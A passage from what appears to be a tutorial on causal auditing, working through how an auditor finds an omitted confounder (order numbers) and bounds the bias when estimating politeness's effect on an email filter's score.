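Each control, support check and relabelling check passes, but the edits give an effect of −0.01 and the adjustment gives −0.04. The auditor looks for emails with the same labels but different scores, and notices that many contain an order number. Adding an order number to an email lowers its score by 0.10. Within each kind of email, 60% of the polite ones have an order number, compared with 30% of the others. This accounts for the difference of −0.10 × (0.6 − 0.3) = −0.03 between the two estimates, and adjusting for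 order numbers as well gives −0.01. The footer control could not have revealed the problem, because the footer was not correlated with order numbers within either kind of email.

The auditor then considers whether W still omits a feature like this. With payment requests and order numbers in W, σν is 0.08. If C_Y is 1 and an omitted feature predicts politeness as well as order numbers do, C_D is 0.39 and the bias could be 0.03 in either direction. The labelled emails alone are therefore consistent with any effect from −0.04 to +0.02. This range is probably too wide, because the remaining variance in the scores comes from differences in polite wording, which the formula treats like omitted features.

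The estimate from the edits doesn't depend on that bound, but it does depend on the editor leaving other features unchanged. The editor changed no payment requests in 300 edits, so the true rate of such changes is at most about 1%. A payment request adds 0.30 to the score, so the resulting error would be at most about 0.003. The auditor can't limit the error in this way for features that nobody labelled.

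The auditor can claim that politeness lowers this filter's score by about 0.01 on average in this company's mail, provided the wordings keep their current proportions and the edits changed nothing else the filter uses. The 0.25 rise from "kindly" is easier to defend, because the auditor measured it directly by changing a few words. If "kindly" replaced "please" often enough to make up more than about 6% of polite wordings, the average effect would become positive.
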